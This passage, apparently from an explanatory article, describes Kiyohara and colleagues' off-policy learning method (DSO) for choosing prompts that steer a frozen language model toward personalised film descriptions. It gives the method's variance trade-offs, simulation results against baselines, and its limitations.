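Both sums are averages over samples, so the developer needs to sample from the two policies but never has to compute the probability of a text. This would suit a closed model, provided the original version and settings are still available. Each update draws new sentences from the current policy and assigns them the logged rewards of similar sentences. To estimate each denominator, the simulations used either 100 samples from the behavior policy or a single model trained beforehand to predict it.

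Wide groups reduce the variance but introduce bias, because sentences within a group may differ in quality and the two policies may favor different ones. Narrow groups bring back the high variance.

Kiyohara and colleagues train a small policy that chooses one of 1,000 prompts for a frozen language model, here Mistral 7B, which then writes a film description for a particular user. In the published version of the work, *An Off-Policy Learning Approach for Steering Sentence Generation towards Personalization*, they explain that applying off-policy learning directly is infeasible because the numbers of possible texts and model parameters are enormous.

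With 50,000 logged descriptions, DSO raised the reward about five times as much as the other methods did on average, measured against descriptions written without a chosen prompt. A trained model simulated the users' rewards. In a fully synthetic test with 1,000 actions, DSO with 500 examples outperformed ordinary importance weighting, a reward predictor alone and a doubly robust method, each of which had 8,000 examples. The doubly robust method's performance dropped sharply once there were 500 or more actions, so even a moderately sized catalogue can be too large for it.

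DSO uses a reward for each sentence rather than votes on pairs. Refitting a reward model for the target policy's pairs would require a group weight for each of the two responses. Kiyohara and colleagues consider a doubly robust version non-trivial and leave it to future work. Long responses are also difficult because two solutions to a math problem can have nearly identical embeddings but differ in the one digit that decides the vote.
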